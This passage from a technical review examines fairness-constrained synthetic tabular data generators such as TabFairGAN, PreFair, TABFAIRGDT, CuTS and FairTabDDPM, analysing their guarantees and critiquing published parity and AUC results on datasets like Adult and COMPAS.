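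The Hilbert-Schmidt paper also defends full independence, because cuts aimed at making one label fair don't make another fair. It argues that when nobody knows what a table will be used for, every column must be treated as a possible label. It concedes that full independence may not be the best aim when the task is known. Knowing the task hardly matters for the hospital's table, because full independence would produce records of pregnant men, which aren't useful for any task.

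### Private generators and other families

Many organisations publish synthetic tables under differential privacy, which adds noise to limit how much any one person's record can affect the output. *PreFair* (Pujol, Gilad and Machanavajjhala, 2022) combines differential privacy with justifiable fairness, which requires every directed path from S to Y to pass through an admissible column. It builds on MST, a generator that links the columns in a tree, joining those that depend most strongly on each other, and then samples each column given its neighbours' values.

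On Adult, MST links sex directly to income. PreFair instead chooses a tree in which the path from sex to income runs through education, so that among people with the same education, sex gives no further information about income. Finding the best such tree is NP-hard (no efficient method is known for all cases), so PreFair uses a greedy algorithm. The greedy algorithm always satisfies the fairness condition but may produce a less faithful table. Pujol and colleagues impose conditional independence but do not claim that their trees show real causes.

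Marital status is admissible in their Adult example but not in the DECAF experiment, and the CFGAN experiment treats the paths through it as the discrimination to be removed. Researchers using the same dataset have drawn opposite conclusions about the column that matters most, and accuracy scores can't be used to determine who is right.

*Portable Causal Fairness Across Synthetic Data Generator Families* tests whether DECAF's cuts work in other generators. It applies all three cuts to nine generators and reports 2,520 runs on Adult and COMPAS. The marginals-based generators, such as MST, fit noisy counts of column pairs, and a cut stops them from using certain pairs. Diffusion models learn to generate records by removing noise from corrupted ones. The diffusion and adversarial generators have one network per column, so they can use surrogate values as DECAF does. The results below are for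 Adult, with classifiers tested on real people's records and the AUC in brackets.

| Family | No cuts | Unawareness | Conditional fairness | Statistical parity |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Marginals-based | 0.210 (0.794) | 0.192 (0.795) | 0.125 (0.737) | 0.103 (0.640) |
| Adversarial | 0.164 (0.770) | 0.144 (0.762) | 0.036 (0.612) | 0.018 (0.535) |
| Diffusion | 0.159 (0.805) | 0.159 (0.805) | 0.039 (0.622) | 0.025 (0.493) |

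The cuts can also reduce the gap in other generators, but the reduction varies with the fairness definition and the dataset. Unawareness did little on Adult, unlike in the original DECAF experiment, though the graphs differed and some had no direct arrow to cut. Conditional fairness removed about three quarters of the gap in the adversarial and diffusion families, but lowered the AUC by 0.16 to 0.18, compared with 0.01 in the DECAF paper. On COMPAS, it removed only 14% to 27% of the gap.

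The paper concludes that diffusion gives the fairest tables, averaged over both datasets. Under parity this is a weak result, because classifiers trained on those tables performed at about chance on both COMPAS and Adult. The marginals-based generators lost less than half as much AUC per arrow cut. They leave out the forbidden pair before fitting, whereas the other two families give a trained network combinations of values that may not have appeared in its training data.

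The paper also reports that the cuts hardly affect realism, because the average distance between real and generated pairs of columns rose by only 0.001 to 0.004. But the cuts mainly change the label, which is in only about one pair in seven, so the average could rise this little even if the cuts considerably damaged the relationships that a classifier needs.

### Equal usefulness for every group

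Andrey, Le Bars and colleagues (2026), in *Disparate Impact in Synthetic Data Generation*, reject the assumption that the real distribution needs correcting. They ask whether a synthetic table is as good a substitute for real data for one group as for another. Let L(k) be the usefulness lost for group k when synthetic records replace real ones, by whatever measure suits the purpose. The generator is fair, within a tolerance τ, if

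$$|L(k)-L(s)|\le\tau\quad\text{for every pair of groups }k\text{ and }s.$$

They call a larger difference "disparate impact", a term that has a different meaning in the FairGAN paper. A perfect copy of the real distribution loses nothing for any group, so it meets this standard but not FairGAN's. A poor table can also meet it if it misrepresents all groups equally badly.

Real generators make errors, which can affect some groups more than others for several reasons. A group with fewer records gives less reliable estimates, and the noise added for privacy is larger relative to its counts. A generator may also be too simple for the relationships in one group but adequate for another's. Andrey and colleagues separated these causes using artificial data with six yes-or-no columns. Reducing one group to 10% of the records put it at a disadvantage with every generator they tested without strict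 privacy noise. Also giving that group more complex relationships increased the disadvantage with the simpler generators.

The next experiment used nearly 490,000 records from the American Community Survey, with about ten times as many white people as Black people. The table gives the average total variation distance between real and synthetic pairs of columns, multiplied by 100, for two generators, MST and AIM, without privacy noise. AIM can represent more complex relationships than MST.

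| Generator | White men | White women | Black men | Black women |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| MST, one model for everyone | 7.6 | 6.9 | 16.0 | 16.4 |
| MST, one model per group | 4.8 | 5.0 | 6.9 | 6.3 |
| AIM, one model for everyone | 3.2 | 3.5 | 12.0 | 11.2 |
| AIM, one model per group | 1.6 | 1.7 | 3.0 | 3.2 |

Some of this difference is unavoidable, because small samples vary more by chance. But fitting a separate AIM model to each group reduced the distance for Black men from 12.0 to 3.0 with the same records, so most of their disadvantage came from sharing a model with a much larger group. Separate models work less well under strict privacy, because the noise added for privacy then overwhelms the smaller groups' counts.

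Training a classifier on records from MST's shared model instead of real data lowered its AUC for predicting income by about 8 points for men and 10 for women, whether white or Black. With separate models, the loss for Black men doubled to about 16 points, even though their records had become much more realistic. Andrey and colleagues conclude that publishers should choose a measure of usefulness that suits the table's purpose.

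Equal usefulness also does not make decisions fair. A classifier trained on a perfect copy of Adult would have the same gap as one trained on the real data. Andrey and colleagues recommend that anyone who wants parity use a learning algorithm designed for it. Leaving parity to the learning algorithm keeps the table accurate for the economist and the medical student, but the publisher has to rely on every later user to choose such an algorithm. The portable-fairness paper argues for cuts inside the generator because users cannot drop them.

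## Generators that enforce fairness without an adversary

FairGAN needs an attribute discriminator because nobody can list in advance every combination of columns that might reveal sex. A generator that only has to give both groups the same rate of favourable labels does not need one, because both rates can be calculated by counting labels in a batch of generated rows. Some generators penalise the difference between the two rates. Others use a formula for dependence, adjust the labels afterwards, or choose S and Y before generating the other columns. These methods offer different guarantees because they cover different columns.

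### A penalty on the parity gap

TabFairGAN, by Rajabi and Garibay, is a Wasserstein generative adversarial network, in which a critic gives each record a score instead of a probability of being real. A constraint stops the score from changing faster than the record does. Under this constraint, the largest possible difference between the average scores of real and generated records is the Wasserstein distance, which is the smallest average distance the generated records would have to move to become the real ones.

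In the second phase of training, the generator minimises

$$-\mathbb{E}[C(\hat x,\hat y,\hat s)]+\lambda_f\Big(P(\hat Y=1\mid\hat S=1)-P(\hat Y=1\mid\hat S=0)\Big),$$

where C is the critic's score and the bracket is the data gap. On Adult, the network trained for 170 passes without the bracket and 30 with it, at λ_f = 0.5. The bracket contains only the label and sex, so it puts no pressure on relationship, occupation or any other proxy. This is why classifiers trained on TabFairGAN's tables had much larger gaps on real people than the tables had in their labels.

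The penalty is also signed, so a gap of −0.2 gives a lower loss than a gap of zero. It pushes the gap down with the same strength whatever its value, and only the critic can counteract this.

A short calculation shows when even a perfect critic would not. TabFairGAN encodes the label as (1, 0) or (0, 1), so changing one label moves a record by √2. Suppose the generator starts from a perfect copy of the data and gives a favourable label to an additional share ε of women. The Wasserstein distance rises by at most √2·P(S=0)·ε, while the penalty falls by λ_f·ε. The change therefore lowers the total loss whenever

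$$\lambda_f>\sqrt2\,P(S=0).$$

This condition does not change at parity, so if one such step is worthwhile, the next one is too, until every woman in the generated data is a high earner. Women make up a third of Adult, which puts the threshold at 0.47, just below the chosen weight of 0.5. The net pull is therefore very weak, and the 30 passes may end before the gap moves far beyond zero. The weights for COMPAS and the law school data were 2.2 and 2.5, which exceed the threshold for a group of any size, so the length of the second phase probably determines the final gap. Training on the Bank Marketing data included only five passes with the penalty.

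When race is the sensitive attribute, the disadvantaged group makes up about 15% of Adult, so the threshold falls to about 0.2 and the net pull at λ_f = 0.5 is several times stronger than for sex. Le Quy and colleagues ran this case in their 2026 test of FairFinGAN, using TabFairGAN's default settings, and the data gap went from 0.1040 to −0.7533. The gap would be −0.74 if every generated non-white person had a favourable label and white people kept their real rate of about 26%.

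The close match suggests that the signed penalty pushed the labels far past parity, but the published results do not give each group's rate, which would be needed to confirm this. The signed penalty also may not fully explain the result, because FairFinGAN's own parity version reached −0.65 too, even though its penalty uses the absolute value of a gap and so does not reward reversing it. However, that penalty still allows the labels to drift, and a critic only weakly penalizes changes in a small group.

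Using the absolute value of the data gap in TabFairGAN's loss would remove the incentive to overshoot parity. The penalty's gradient would be just as strong but would change direction at parity.

### A kernel measure of dependence

The Hilbert-Schmidt independence criterion (HSIC) can measure the dependence between S and whole records without training a network. It requires two kernels, which are functions that measure similarity. One compares two people's records and the other compares their values of S. For n people, the first kernel gives an n × n matrix K of similarities between records, and the second gives a matrix L of similarities between values of S. The criterion is

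$$\mathrm{HSIC}(K,L)=\frac{1}{(n-1)^2}\,\mathrm{tr}(KHLH),$$

where H is a matrix that subtracts averages and tr is the sum of the diagonal. HSIC is large when people with similar records also tend to have the same value of S.

A parity penalty misses the dependence in the earlier example of degrees and long hours, where neither column has a parity gap but the two together reveal everybody's sex. Each of the four possible records is equally common and belongs to only one sex. To compute HSIC, let the record kernel be 1 for identical records and 0 otherwise, and the sex kernel be 1 for people of the same sex and −1 otherwise. Two people drawn at random have identical records a quarter of the time, and such pairs are always of the same sex, so HSIC is 0.25 in a large table. If sex were independent of the records, identical pairs would be of the same sex only half the time, and HSIC would be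 zero.

The kernel determines which kinds of dependence the criterion can detect. A linear kernel multiplies the two people's values column by column and adds the results. It detects only correlations between single columns and S, so the criterion is zero in this example. A Gaussian kernel, in which similarity falls smoothly with distance, can detect any form of dependence if there are enough records.

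Despite its title, *Achieving Hilbert-Schmidt Independence Under Rényi Differential Privacy* does not compute HSIC between records and S. Its generator, FLIP, has an autoencoder that compresses each row into a list of numbers, and a second model that generates new lists. The autoencoder first learns to reproduce real rows. A later phase adjusts it so that its artificial neurons behave alike for men and women, as measured by centred kernel alignment, a version of HSIC rescaled to lie between 0 and 1:

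$$\mathrm{CKA}(K,L)=\frac{\mathrm{HSIC}(K,L)}{\sqrt{\mathrm{HSIC}(K,K)\,\mathrm{HSIC}(L,L)}}.$$

K describes how similar the neurons' activations are to one another among men, and L describes the same among women. Training pushes the alignment toward 1.

An alignment of 1 does not imply independence. Suppose the women's activations were the men's with every sign reversed. The neurons would relate to one another in the same way in both groups, so the alignment would be 1. But a neuron that was always positive for men would always be negative for women, so it would reveal everyone's sex. FLIP also penalises the distance from the representation it learned first, which makes such an extreme case unlikely. Still, the paper claims only that alignment encourages independence, and it tests the result with attackers. On Adult, raising the fairness weight above 4 kept making the records less realistic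 but no longer improved the measures of how well they hid sex.

FLIP's formal guarantee is Rényi differential privacy, which uses the Rényi divergence to measure one person's influence on the result. To achieve this, training caps each record's influence on every update and adds noise.

This complicates another of FLIP's fairness measures, training on equal numbers of men and women. In Adult, each woman then has to appear in training batches about twice as often as each man. Privacy loss grows with the square of this frequency in the paper's bound, so women would lose about four times as much privacy at the same noise level. To compensate, FLIP caps each woman's influence more tightly, at about half the men's cap if one follows that bound. Where records reach their caps, the women in a balanced batch have half as much total influence as the men, the same as in an unbalanced batch with two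 men for every woman, so privacy protection can cancel much of the benefit of balancing.

### Resampling the label

*TABFAIRGDT* uses decision trees to generate one column at a time. It fills the first column by randomly sampling real values. For each later column, it trains a tree on real records to predict that column from the earlier ones. The tree sorts records into groups called leaves, such as people under 25 without a degree, and stores how often each value occurs in each leaf. Each artificial record is sorted by the same tree and gets a value drawn at random according to the frequencies in its leaf. The sensitive attribute S is generated after all the features. The label is generated last, using a tree that takes only the features as input.

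Fairness enters only at the label:

1. For each leaf, calculate how much reversing its yes-or-no prediction would change the parity gap and the accuracy.
2. Select leaves one at a time, starting with the largest reduction in the gap per unit of lost accuracy, until the predictions have no gap.
3. In the selected leaves, replace the probability p of a favourable label with

$$p'=(1-\lambda)\,p+\lambda\,(1-p).$$

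With p = 0.8 and λ = 0.3, the new probability is 0.7 × 0.8 + 0.3 × 0.2 = 0.62. At λ = 1 the formula gives 0.2, but the paper's example gives 0, which would make refusal certain at that leaf.

The method selects leaves by their yes-or-no predictions but draws labels from their probabilities, so parity in the predictions does not ensure parity in the labels. Consider a tree with three leaves:

| Leaf | Share of men | Share of women | Original p | p at λ = 1 |
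|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 30% | 30% | 0.8 | 0.8 |
| B | 20% | 0% | 0.8 | 0.2 |
| C | 50% | 70% | 0.1 | 0.1 |

The tree originally predicts a high income for 50% of men and 30% of women. Reversing leaf B closes that gap. The gap in the drawn labels starts at 0.14 and falls only to 0.10 at λ = 0.3 and 0.02 at λ = 1.

The features keep their real distribution, so the table reveals sex as clearly as the real data does and avoids the male wives and female husbands that other fair generators produce. A man and a woman in the same leaf have the same chance of a favourable label, unlike in the tables that Krchova and colleagues corrected for strong statistical parity. A classifier can therefore learn the new labels without using sex. Resampling makes certain features less useful for predicting income, and this kind of change can carry over to real people. On Adult, the classifier gap on real records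 fell from 0.178 to a still substantial 0.078 at λ = 1, the strongest setting.

### Constraints written by the data owner

*CuTS* (Vero, Balunović and Vechev, 2024) lets the data owner write the requirements as a short program. The program can, for example, forbid people under 25 with doctorates or require men and women to have the same average age. The generator first learns to reproduce how often combinations of values across sets of three columns occur in the real data, then trains further with a penalty for each requirement. Discarding any row that breaks a logical rule guarantees those rules, but requirements about averages and fairness are enforced only through penalties, so they may not hold exactly.

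To enforce statistical parity, CuTS trains a small classifier on the generated rows at every step, measures the classifier's parity gap on reference data, and adjusts the generator to reduce that gap. Unless the data owner also asks for differential privacy, the reference data is the original table, so the penalty targets a classifier's decisions about real people rather than the generated labels.

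Another command aims to make sex unpredictable. On Adult, it reduced a gradient-boosting classifier's balanced accuracy at predicting sex from 83.3% to 50.2%, while accuracy on income stayed at 84.4%. The drop is limited evidence, because a table with a random sex column would pass the same test. The nearly unchanged income accuracy suggests that the features kept most of their information.

### Choosing S and Y before the features

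During training, a diffusion model corrupts records in steps. Each step adds a little random noise to numerical columns and gives categorical columns a small chance of changing to a random category. A network learns to undo the steps one by one, and can then turn pure noise into a new record.

FairTabDDPM, which Yang, Yu and colleagues (2024), in *Balanced Mixed-Type Tabular Data Synthesis with Diffusion Models*, developed for tables, also gives this network the label and one or more sensitive attributes. For each condition c, such as "woman" or "high income", the network estimates the noise with and without knowing c, and the generator adds a weighted difference:

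$$\epsilon=\epsilon(x_t)+\sum_i w_i\big[\epsilon(x_t,c_i)-\epsilon(x_t)\big].$$

Here x_t is the partly noisy record and the weights w_i control how strongly each condition shapes it. To make the generated data fair, Yang and colleagues draw the conditions, which are the label and the sensitive attributes, from a balanced joint distribution. Men and women are then equally common among high earners and among low earners, so the data gap is zero apart from chance variation.

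The features still depend on sex, because the network generates them for a person of a given sex and income. Suppose half of each sex are high earners. Among high earners, 80% of men and 60% of women hold a well-paid occupation, compared with 40% of men and 20% of women among low earners. Overall, 70% of people in the occupation have a high income, compared with 30% of everyone else. The best classifier that uses only occupation therefore predicts a high income for everyone in it, which includes 60% of men and 40% of women. Its predictions have a gap of 0.20 between the sexes even though the labels have none.

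In *Towards Universal Debiasing for Language Models-based Tabular Data Generation*, Li, Liu and colleagues (2025) start from a version of the language model GPT-2 that writes each table row as text, with phrases such as "age is 20". The model assigns an explicit probability to every value, so they can calculate the mutual information between columns without a discriminator.

The data owner selects a set of advantaged columns, A, such as income and education, that should not depend on any sensitive attribute. With P for the original model and Q for the fairer one, the aim is to minimise

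$$I_Q(S;A)+\beta\,D_{KL}(P\,\|\,Q),$$

where S now stands for all the sensitive attributes together and the second term is the Kullback-Leibler divergence between the two models. If the mutual information is zero, every advantaged column is independent of every combination of sensitive attributes. This would rule out the column that separate adversaries for sex and race both miss, provided that the column belongs to A.

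Li and colleagues propose two methods. UDF-DPO generates rows, gives a higher score to those in which S says little about A, and fine-tunes the language model to prefer them. UDF-MIX leaves the language model unchanged. It generates S first, then A, then the remaining columns, and alters only how it draws A:

$$Q(A\mid S)=\lambda\,P(A)+(1-\lambda)\,P(A\mid S).$$

At λ = 0 this is the original model, and at λ = 1 the advantaged columns are independent of S. A small network chooses a λ for each group. Li and colleagues prove that the remaining mutual information and the divergence from the original model add up to at most the original mutual information. In the earlier example where 80% of men and 20% of women work long hours, λ = ½ changes the shares to 65% and 35%. The mutual information falls from 0.193 to 0.046, and the divergence is 0.054, for a total of 0.100.

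The remaining columns still depend on S. In the Adult experiment, A contained only income and education, so the relationship column could still reveal sex. At λ = 1, UDF-MIX has the same structure as FairTabDDPM, with labels independent of S and features generated from both, so the occupation example applies to it too. The income classifier's gap between the sexes was still about 6 percentage points with UDF-MIX's rows, compared with 17 with the unmodified language model's rows.

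### Equal group sizes and equal distributions

*FairDiffuseVQVAE* also generates records for a chosen value of S, but does not fix the label. Its autoencoder represents each record as eight codes from a learned list of 1,024. To generate a new record, the system sets S to 0 or 1 with equal probability, picks eight codes at random, decodes them into a rough record, and refines it with a diffusion model that takes S as an input. The paper states that drawing S uniformly gives statistical parity "by construction".

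This confuses the size of the groups with what happens inside them. The two rates that statistical parity compares do not depend on how many men or women there are. In Adult, with a generator that reproduces each sex perfectly:

| Table | Men and women | High earners among men and women | Data gap |
|---|---|---|---|
| Real proportions | 67% and 33% | 31% and 11% | 0.20 |
| S drawn uniformly | 50% and 50% | 31% and 11% | 0.20 |

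Only the overall share of high earners changes, from 24% to 21%. The paper's formula for a classifier's gap is the difference between its average predictions for the two groups, and does not include the probability of drawing each group.

FairDiffuseVQVAE uses the same kind of guidance as FairTabDDPM, with a weight w for S. At w = 0, the refining network would not use S. At w = 1, it reproduces the distribution it has learned for each group, and higher weights emphasise what is distinctive about the group. The method requires w to be at least 1, and the experiments use 1. Guidance should therefore leave the groups as different as before or make them more different, although the paper says it pulls their distributions together.

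Classifiers trained on its tables did become fairer on real records, but something other than the uniform draw must explain this, possibly the random codes. The refining network receives a rough version of a real row during training, but a row decoded from eight unrelated codes during generation. This could weaken the relationships between the features and the label, including those that involve proxies for sex. The large loss of accuracy fits this explanation, though the experiments do not test it. The fairness results also varied considerably between random seeds. The paper states in its limitations section that the method has no theoretical guarantee and that counterexamples may exist.

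### What each method makes independent

| Method | What becomes independent of S | Effect on the features | Guarantee |
|---|---|---|---|
| TabFairGAN | The label, approximately | No deliberate change; proxies remain | None; the penalty can reverse the gap |
| FLIP | The whole record, as an aim | Deliberately changed | Differential privacy, but not independence |
| TABFAIRGDT | The label, approximately | Unchanged | None for the drawn labels |
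| CuTS | Whatever the owner's program specifies | May change to meet the requirements | Logical rules always hold; fairness is only a penalty |
| FairTabDDPM | The label | Still depend on S for a given label | No data gap, apart from chance |
| UDF-MIX | The advantaged columns, fully only at λ = 1 | Other columns still depend on S | A limit on remaining dependence plus divergence from the original model |
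| FairDiffuseVQVAE | Nothing by construction | No deliberate change | Equal group sizes, apart from chance |

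## What comparative tests found

Six studies compare several fair generators, or alternatives to them, in the same test. In four of them, researchers tested their own methods: Le Quy and colleagues tested FairFinGAN, Li and colleagues tested UDF-DPO and UDF-MIX, and *FairDiffuseVQVAE* and *TABFAIRGDT* tested the generators of those names. The other two introduced no generator. In *Synthetic Tabular Data Generation for Class Imbalance and Fairness*, Panagiotou, Roy and Ntoutsi (2024), who all later worked on TabFairGDT, used ordinary generators to add rows for under-represented groups. In *Where to Intervene?*, Angelozzi and Arcolezi (2026) compared ways of making classifiers fair when they learn from private synthetic data.

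| Study | Datasets | Classifiers | Repetitions | Test records |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Le Quy and colleagues | 5 | 4 | Five-fold cross-validation | Apparently generated |
| *FairDiffuseVQVAE* | 3 | 2 | 3 random seeds | Real |
| *TABFAIRGDT* | 6 | 1 | 3 data splits | Real |
| Li and colleagues | 3 | 1 | Not stated | Not stated |
| Panagiotou and colleagues | 4 | 1 | 3 folds, 2 seeds | Real |
| Angelozzi and Arcolezi | 4 | 3 | 20 seeds | Real |

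Only Li and colleagues included FairGAN. In most of the other comparisons, TabFairGAN represents the adversarial methods, but its only adversary is trained to assess how realistic the records are, so those results provide little evidence about FairGAN's attribute discriminator.

### Perfect parity from a constant prediction

Le Quy and colleagues trained a neural network on TabFairGAN's version of Adult and measured a parity gap of exactly zero between men and women. The network's balanced accuracy, the average of its accuracy on high earners and on low earners, was 0.5, the score a classifier gets when it gives everyone the same prediction.

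A constant classifier also satisfies equalized odds. If it predicts a low income for everyone, it recognises 0% of high earners and mistakes 0% of low earners for high earners, among both men and women. Nearly constant classifiers come close to satisfying it. The table compares one of each kind, using the real proportions in the Adult dataset.

| Measure | Accepts nobody | Accepts 2% of people, all high-earning men |
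|---|---|---|
| Parity gap | 0 | 0.03 |
| Difference in true positive rates | 0 | 0.10 |
| Lower acceptance rate divided by higher | Undefined | 0 |
| Accuracy | 76% | 78% |
| Balanced accuracy | 0.50 | 0.54 |
| Difference between the groups' accuracies | 0.20 | 0.17 |

The second classifier accepts no women, yet its parity gap is smaller than most of those in the six studies. The flaws in both classifiers show up in balanced accuracy and the ratio of acceptance rates. They also show up in the difference in accuracy between women and men, because predicting a low income for everyone is right for 89% of women but only 69% of men. Ordinary accuracy is informative only when compared with the share of records in the larger class.

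A high AUC doesn't rule out the problem, because AUC measures how well a classifier's scores rank people, regardless of the threshold for acceptance. In Li and colleagues' test, a network trained on DECAF's version of Adult had an AUC of 0.868 and a gap of 0.011, but its accuracy was 76.0%, about what a constant prediction would achieve. The network probably ranked people well but gave very few of them a score above the threshold. A lender who lowered the threshold to approve more people could find a much larger gap.

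The choice of classifier can also make data look fair when no fair generator was used. Le Quy and colleagues used default settings throughout, and on the original Adult data their neural network had a gap of 0.024, compared with 0.199 for a decision tree. But the network's balanced accuracy was only 0.557, because it rarely predicted a high income correctly. On a dataset of credit card clients, the network had a balanced accuracy of about 0.50 and a gap between the sexes of at most 0.0003 for every training table, including the original, so its results can't be used to distinguish a fair table from an unfair one.

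### Tests on generated records

Le Quy and colleagues almost certainly took their test records from the generated tables, although the paper does not state this outright. The evidence is the accuracy of the constant classifiers, which equals the share of test records in the class they predict. On real Adult records, always predicting low income would score 75.2%, but the constant network trained on TabFairGAN's table scored 71.9%. On German Credit, a constant logistic regression trained on an ordinary network's table scored 81.3%, although only 70% of the real applicants have good credit.

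The decision trees support the same conclusion. In the Adult dataset, the gap between men and women in each tree's predictions was within 0.01 of the gap in the labels of its training table. On real records, by contrast, Rajabi and Garibay had found a much larger gap in the predictions than in TabFairGAN's labels. The fairness figures for FairFinGAN's classifiers are therefore weak evidence of how fair their decisions about real people would be.

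Le Quy and colleagues measured the gaps in the labels themselves, which do not depend on a test set, for eight combinations of dataset and sensitive attribute. One of FairFinGAN's two versions had the smallest gap in six of them. But its parity version made the gap smaller than in the original data in only six cases, the same number as CTGAN, an ordinary adversarial network with no fairness term. TabFairGAN did so in three. The paper does not report how much results varied between training runs, and some differences are small enough to be chance. In a table of 1,000 loan applicants, random sampling alone typically shifts the gap by about 0.03.

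Near-random predictions can also produce parity. A nearest-neighbour classifier trained on FairFinGAN's parity version of the Dutch census had a gap of −0.002, while the labels in that table had a gap of 0.292. The classifier was right for 49% of people in a dataset whose classes are almost equal in size.

### Decision trees against deep generators

*TABFAIRGDT* offers a better test because its classifiers made predictions for real people whose records no generator had seen. It compares its decision-tree generator with TabFairGAN, CuTS, PreFair, TabularARGN and FSMOTE. TabularARGN is MOSTLY AI's neural generator, which corrects the label in the way Krchova and colleagues proposed. FSMOTE adds rows to small subgroups by interpolating between similar real records. Each method ran at its strongest fairness setting, and the classifier was LightGBM, a form of gradient boosting. The table gives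 the parity gap, with the AUC in brackets. The sensitive attribute is marital status in Bank Marketing and sex elsewhere.

| Training data | Adult | Dutch census | Bank Marketing | KDD Census | Utah income | Alabama income |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Real | 0.178 (0.926) | 0.188 (0.896) | 0.038 (0.931) | 0.046 (0.948) | 0.196 (0.889) | 0.111 (0.857) |
| TabFairGDT | 0.078 (0.906) | 0.062 (0.873) | 0.025 (0.919) | 0.020 (0.935) | 0.128 (0.870) | 0.066 (0.844) |
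| TabularARGN | 0.071 (0.901) | 0.144 (0.887) | 0.019 (0.911) | 0.035 (0.934) | 0.136 (0.874) | 0.038 (0.838) |
| TabFairGAN | 0.043 (0.830) | 0.163 (0.883) | 0.071 (0.716) | 0.181 (0.827) | 0.086 (0.840) | 0.025 (0.822) |
| CuTS | 0.145 (0.905) | no gap given (0.500) | 0.016 (0.896) | 0.008 (0.925) | 0.148 (0.845) | 0.069 (0.733) |
| FSMOTE | 0.225 (0.919) | 0.153 (0.893) | 0.051 (0.919) | 0.060 (0.937) | 0.150 (0.885) | 0.076 (0.851) |
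| PreFair | 0.057 (0.760) | 0.105 (0.804) | no gap given (0.511) | no gap given (0.613) | 0.032 (0.729) | 0.033 (0.715) |

TabFairGDT and TabularARGN were the only methods that reduced the gap on all six datasets while keeping the AUC within 0.025 of its value on real data. Both address fairness only in the last step, when they generate the label. TabFairGAN and CuTS each had the smallest gap on two datasets, and PreFair and TabFairGDT on one each. TabFairGAN cut the gap by three quarters on Adult but quadrupled it on KDD Census, where high earners are rare.

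The paper's summary overstates the contrast with TabFairGAN. It reports that TabFairGDT reduced the gap by 48% on average, while TabFairGAN increased it by 26%. These averages are supposed to leave out failures, such as a gap larger than on real data. Recalculating them from the individual results shows that FSMOTE's average leaves out its three failures, but TabFairGAN's includes its two. Without those two, TabFairGAN's average would be a reduction of about 56%. The two published averages are therefore not comparable, although the 56% figure would overstate the performance of a method that failed on a third of the datasets.

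A classifier trained on CuTS's synthetic version of the Dutch census had an AUC of exactly 0.5, which is no better than chance. The paper rightly leaves out the parity gap for this classifier instead of reporting it as zero.

The tree-based method, TabFairGDT, was also faster. For 10,000 rows with ten columns, it took about one second on an ordinary processor, while TabFairGAN took 72 seconds and CuTS 883 seconds with a graphics card available.

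### Adding rows to the smaller groups

Panagiotou and colleagues tested an even simpler approach, keeping the real records and adding artificial ones until the groups were balanced. They used five ordinary generators and four rules for what to add, then trained XGBoost, another form of gradient boosting, without the sex column. The results for Adult are given as ranges across the five generators.

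| Rows added | Gap in the training labels | Classifier gap on real records |
|---|---|---|
| None | 0.20 | 0.178 |
| High earners, until they are half of each sex | 0 | 0.149 to 0.189 |
| Until all four combinations of sex and income are equal in size | 0 | 0.161 to 0.194 |
| Women, with their income distribution unchanged | 0.20 | 0.148 to 0.162 |
| Women, until the same share of them as of men are high earners | 0 | 0.117 to 0.152 |

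Three of the rules give the training labels perfect parity, but their effects on real people differ widely. Making all four combinations of group and label equal in size increased the classifier's gap between groups with four of the five generators. This is probably because half the training labels are then favourable, so the classifier accepts more people overall, which allows a larger difference between the groups.

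The smallest gap, 0.117, came from CART, the kind of decision-tree generator that TabFairGDT later extended. Accuracy fell only from 86.8% to 85.7%. However, the difference in true positive rates between the sexes rose from 0.059 to 0.109, a side effect also seen with FairGAN's tables. TabFairGAN had a gap of 0.123 in the same test, but its accuracy was 53.9%, far below that of a constant prediction.

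Rebalancing did not help everywhere. In the credit card client data, the original gap was only 0.023, and the gaps after rebalancing ranged from 0.019 to 0.033. Rebalancing also can't replace a synthetic table meant to protect privacy when published, because the training data still contains every real record.

Panagiotou and colleagues also balanced sex and race together on Adult, though without TabFairGAN. The gap across the combined groups was 0.221 with real data. Using CART to give every group the same share of high earners reduced it to 0.163, but making every combination of sex, race and income equal in size raised it to 0.243. High-earning women who are not white make up about 0.5% of the table, fewer than 200 people, so a generator has few examples to learn from when creating more.

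### FairGAN in a later comparison

Li and colleagues compared FairGAN, TabFairGAN and DECAF with their own methods, which start from GReaT, a language model that generates table rows. A neural network predicted income in the Adult dataset, where the sensitive attribute was sex, and approval in a credit application dataset, where it was race. The weight β sets how closely their methods stay to the original model, and the table shows results for its lowest value, 0.1.

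| Training data | Adult accuracy | Adult AUC | Adult gap | Credit accuracy | Credit AUC | Credit gap |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Real | 84.1% | 0.905 | 0.198 | 86.1% | 0.889 | 0.259 |
| GReaT | 84.3% | 0.894 | 0.173 | 87.4% | 0.871 | 0.234 |
| FairGAN | 75.7% | 0.744 | 0.063 | 84.2% | 0.884 | 0.034 |
| TabFairGAN | 80.6% | 0.834 | 0.042 | 82.3% | 0.842 | 0.042 |
| DECAF | 76.0% | 0.868 | 0.011 | 85.9% | 0.875 | 0.022 |
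| UDF-MIX | 82.1% | 0.864 | 0.060 | 88.8% | 0.895 | 0.177 |
| UDF-DPO | 76.4% | 0.817 | 0.014 | 70.4% | 0.788 | 0.055 |

FairGAN did badly on Adult. UDF-MIX had almost the same gap with an AUC 0.12 higher, and FairGAN's accuracy was no better than predicting the same class for every record. In FairGAN's original test, classifiers trained on its tables were about 82% accurate. But on the credit data, FairGAN removed most of the gap with hardly any loss of AUC and did better than both new methods. The credit results for UDF-MIX at higher values of β are identical to its Adult results, including the standard deviations, so at least one set must be a copying error.

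Li and colleagues also tested whether a table made fair for one task stays fair for another. On Adult, the second task was to predict education, with race as the sensitive attribute. FairGAN's gap was 0.229, compared with 0.073 for real data, and its AUC was 0.483, slightly worse than guessing. This is not a proper test of the claim that FairGAN's data suit any label, because its attribute discriminator was trained to detect sex, so the training did not push the generator to remove information about race.

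The data on school students allows a better test because both tasks use the same four sensitive attributes and only the label changes. For the grade given to FairGAN in advance, the gap was 0.063, compared with 0.089 for real data. For the other grade, it was 0.088, compared with 0.094. Most of the benefit disappeared for the other grade, though the standard deviations of 0.013 to 0.018 are too large for a firm conclusion.

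### Datasets and random seeds

*FairDiffuseVQVAE* reuses a benchmark by Yang and colleagues, which covers the Adult, Bank Marketing and COMPAS datasets. It measures parity by dividing the lower group's acceptance rate by the higher group's, so 1 is perfect. Only the figures for FairDiffuseVQVAE are new, and those for other methods come from the earlier benchmark. The AUC is in brackets.

| Training data | Adult | Bank Marketing | COMPAS | Mean |
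|---|---|---|---|---|
| Real | 0.309 | 0.402 | 0.675 | 0.462 |
| TabSyn, no fairness term | 0.281 (0.911) | 0.336 (0.919) | 0.697 (0.749) | 0.438 (0.860) |
| FairCB, resampling | 0.286 (0.915) | 0.719 (0.907) | 0.675 (0.771) | 0.560 (0.864) |
| FairTGAN, adversarial | 0.554 (0.881) | 0.338 (0.863) | 0.448 (0.705) | 0.447 (0.816) |
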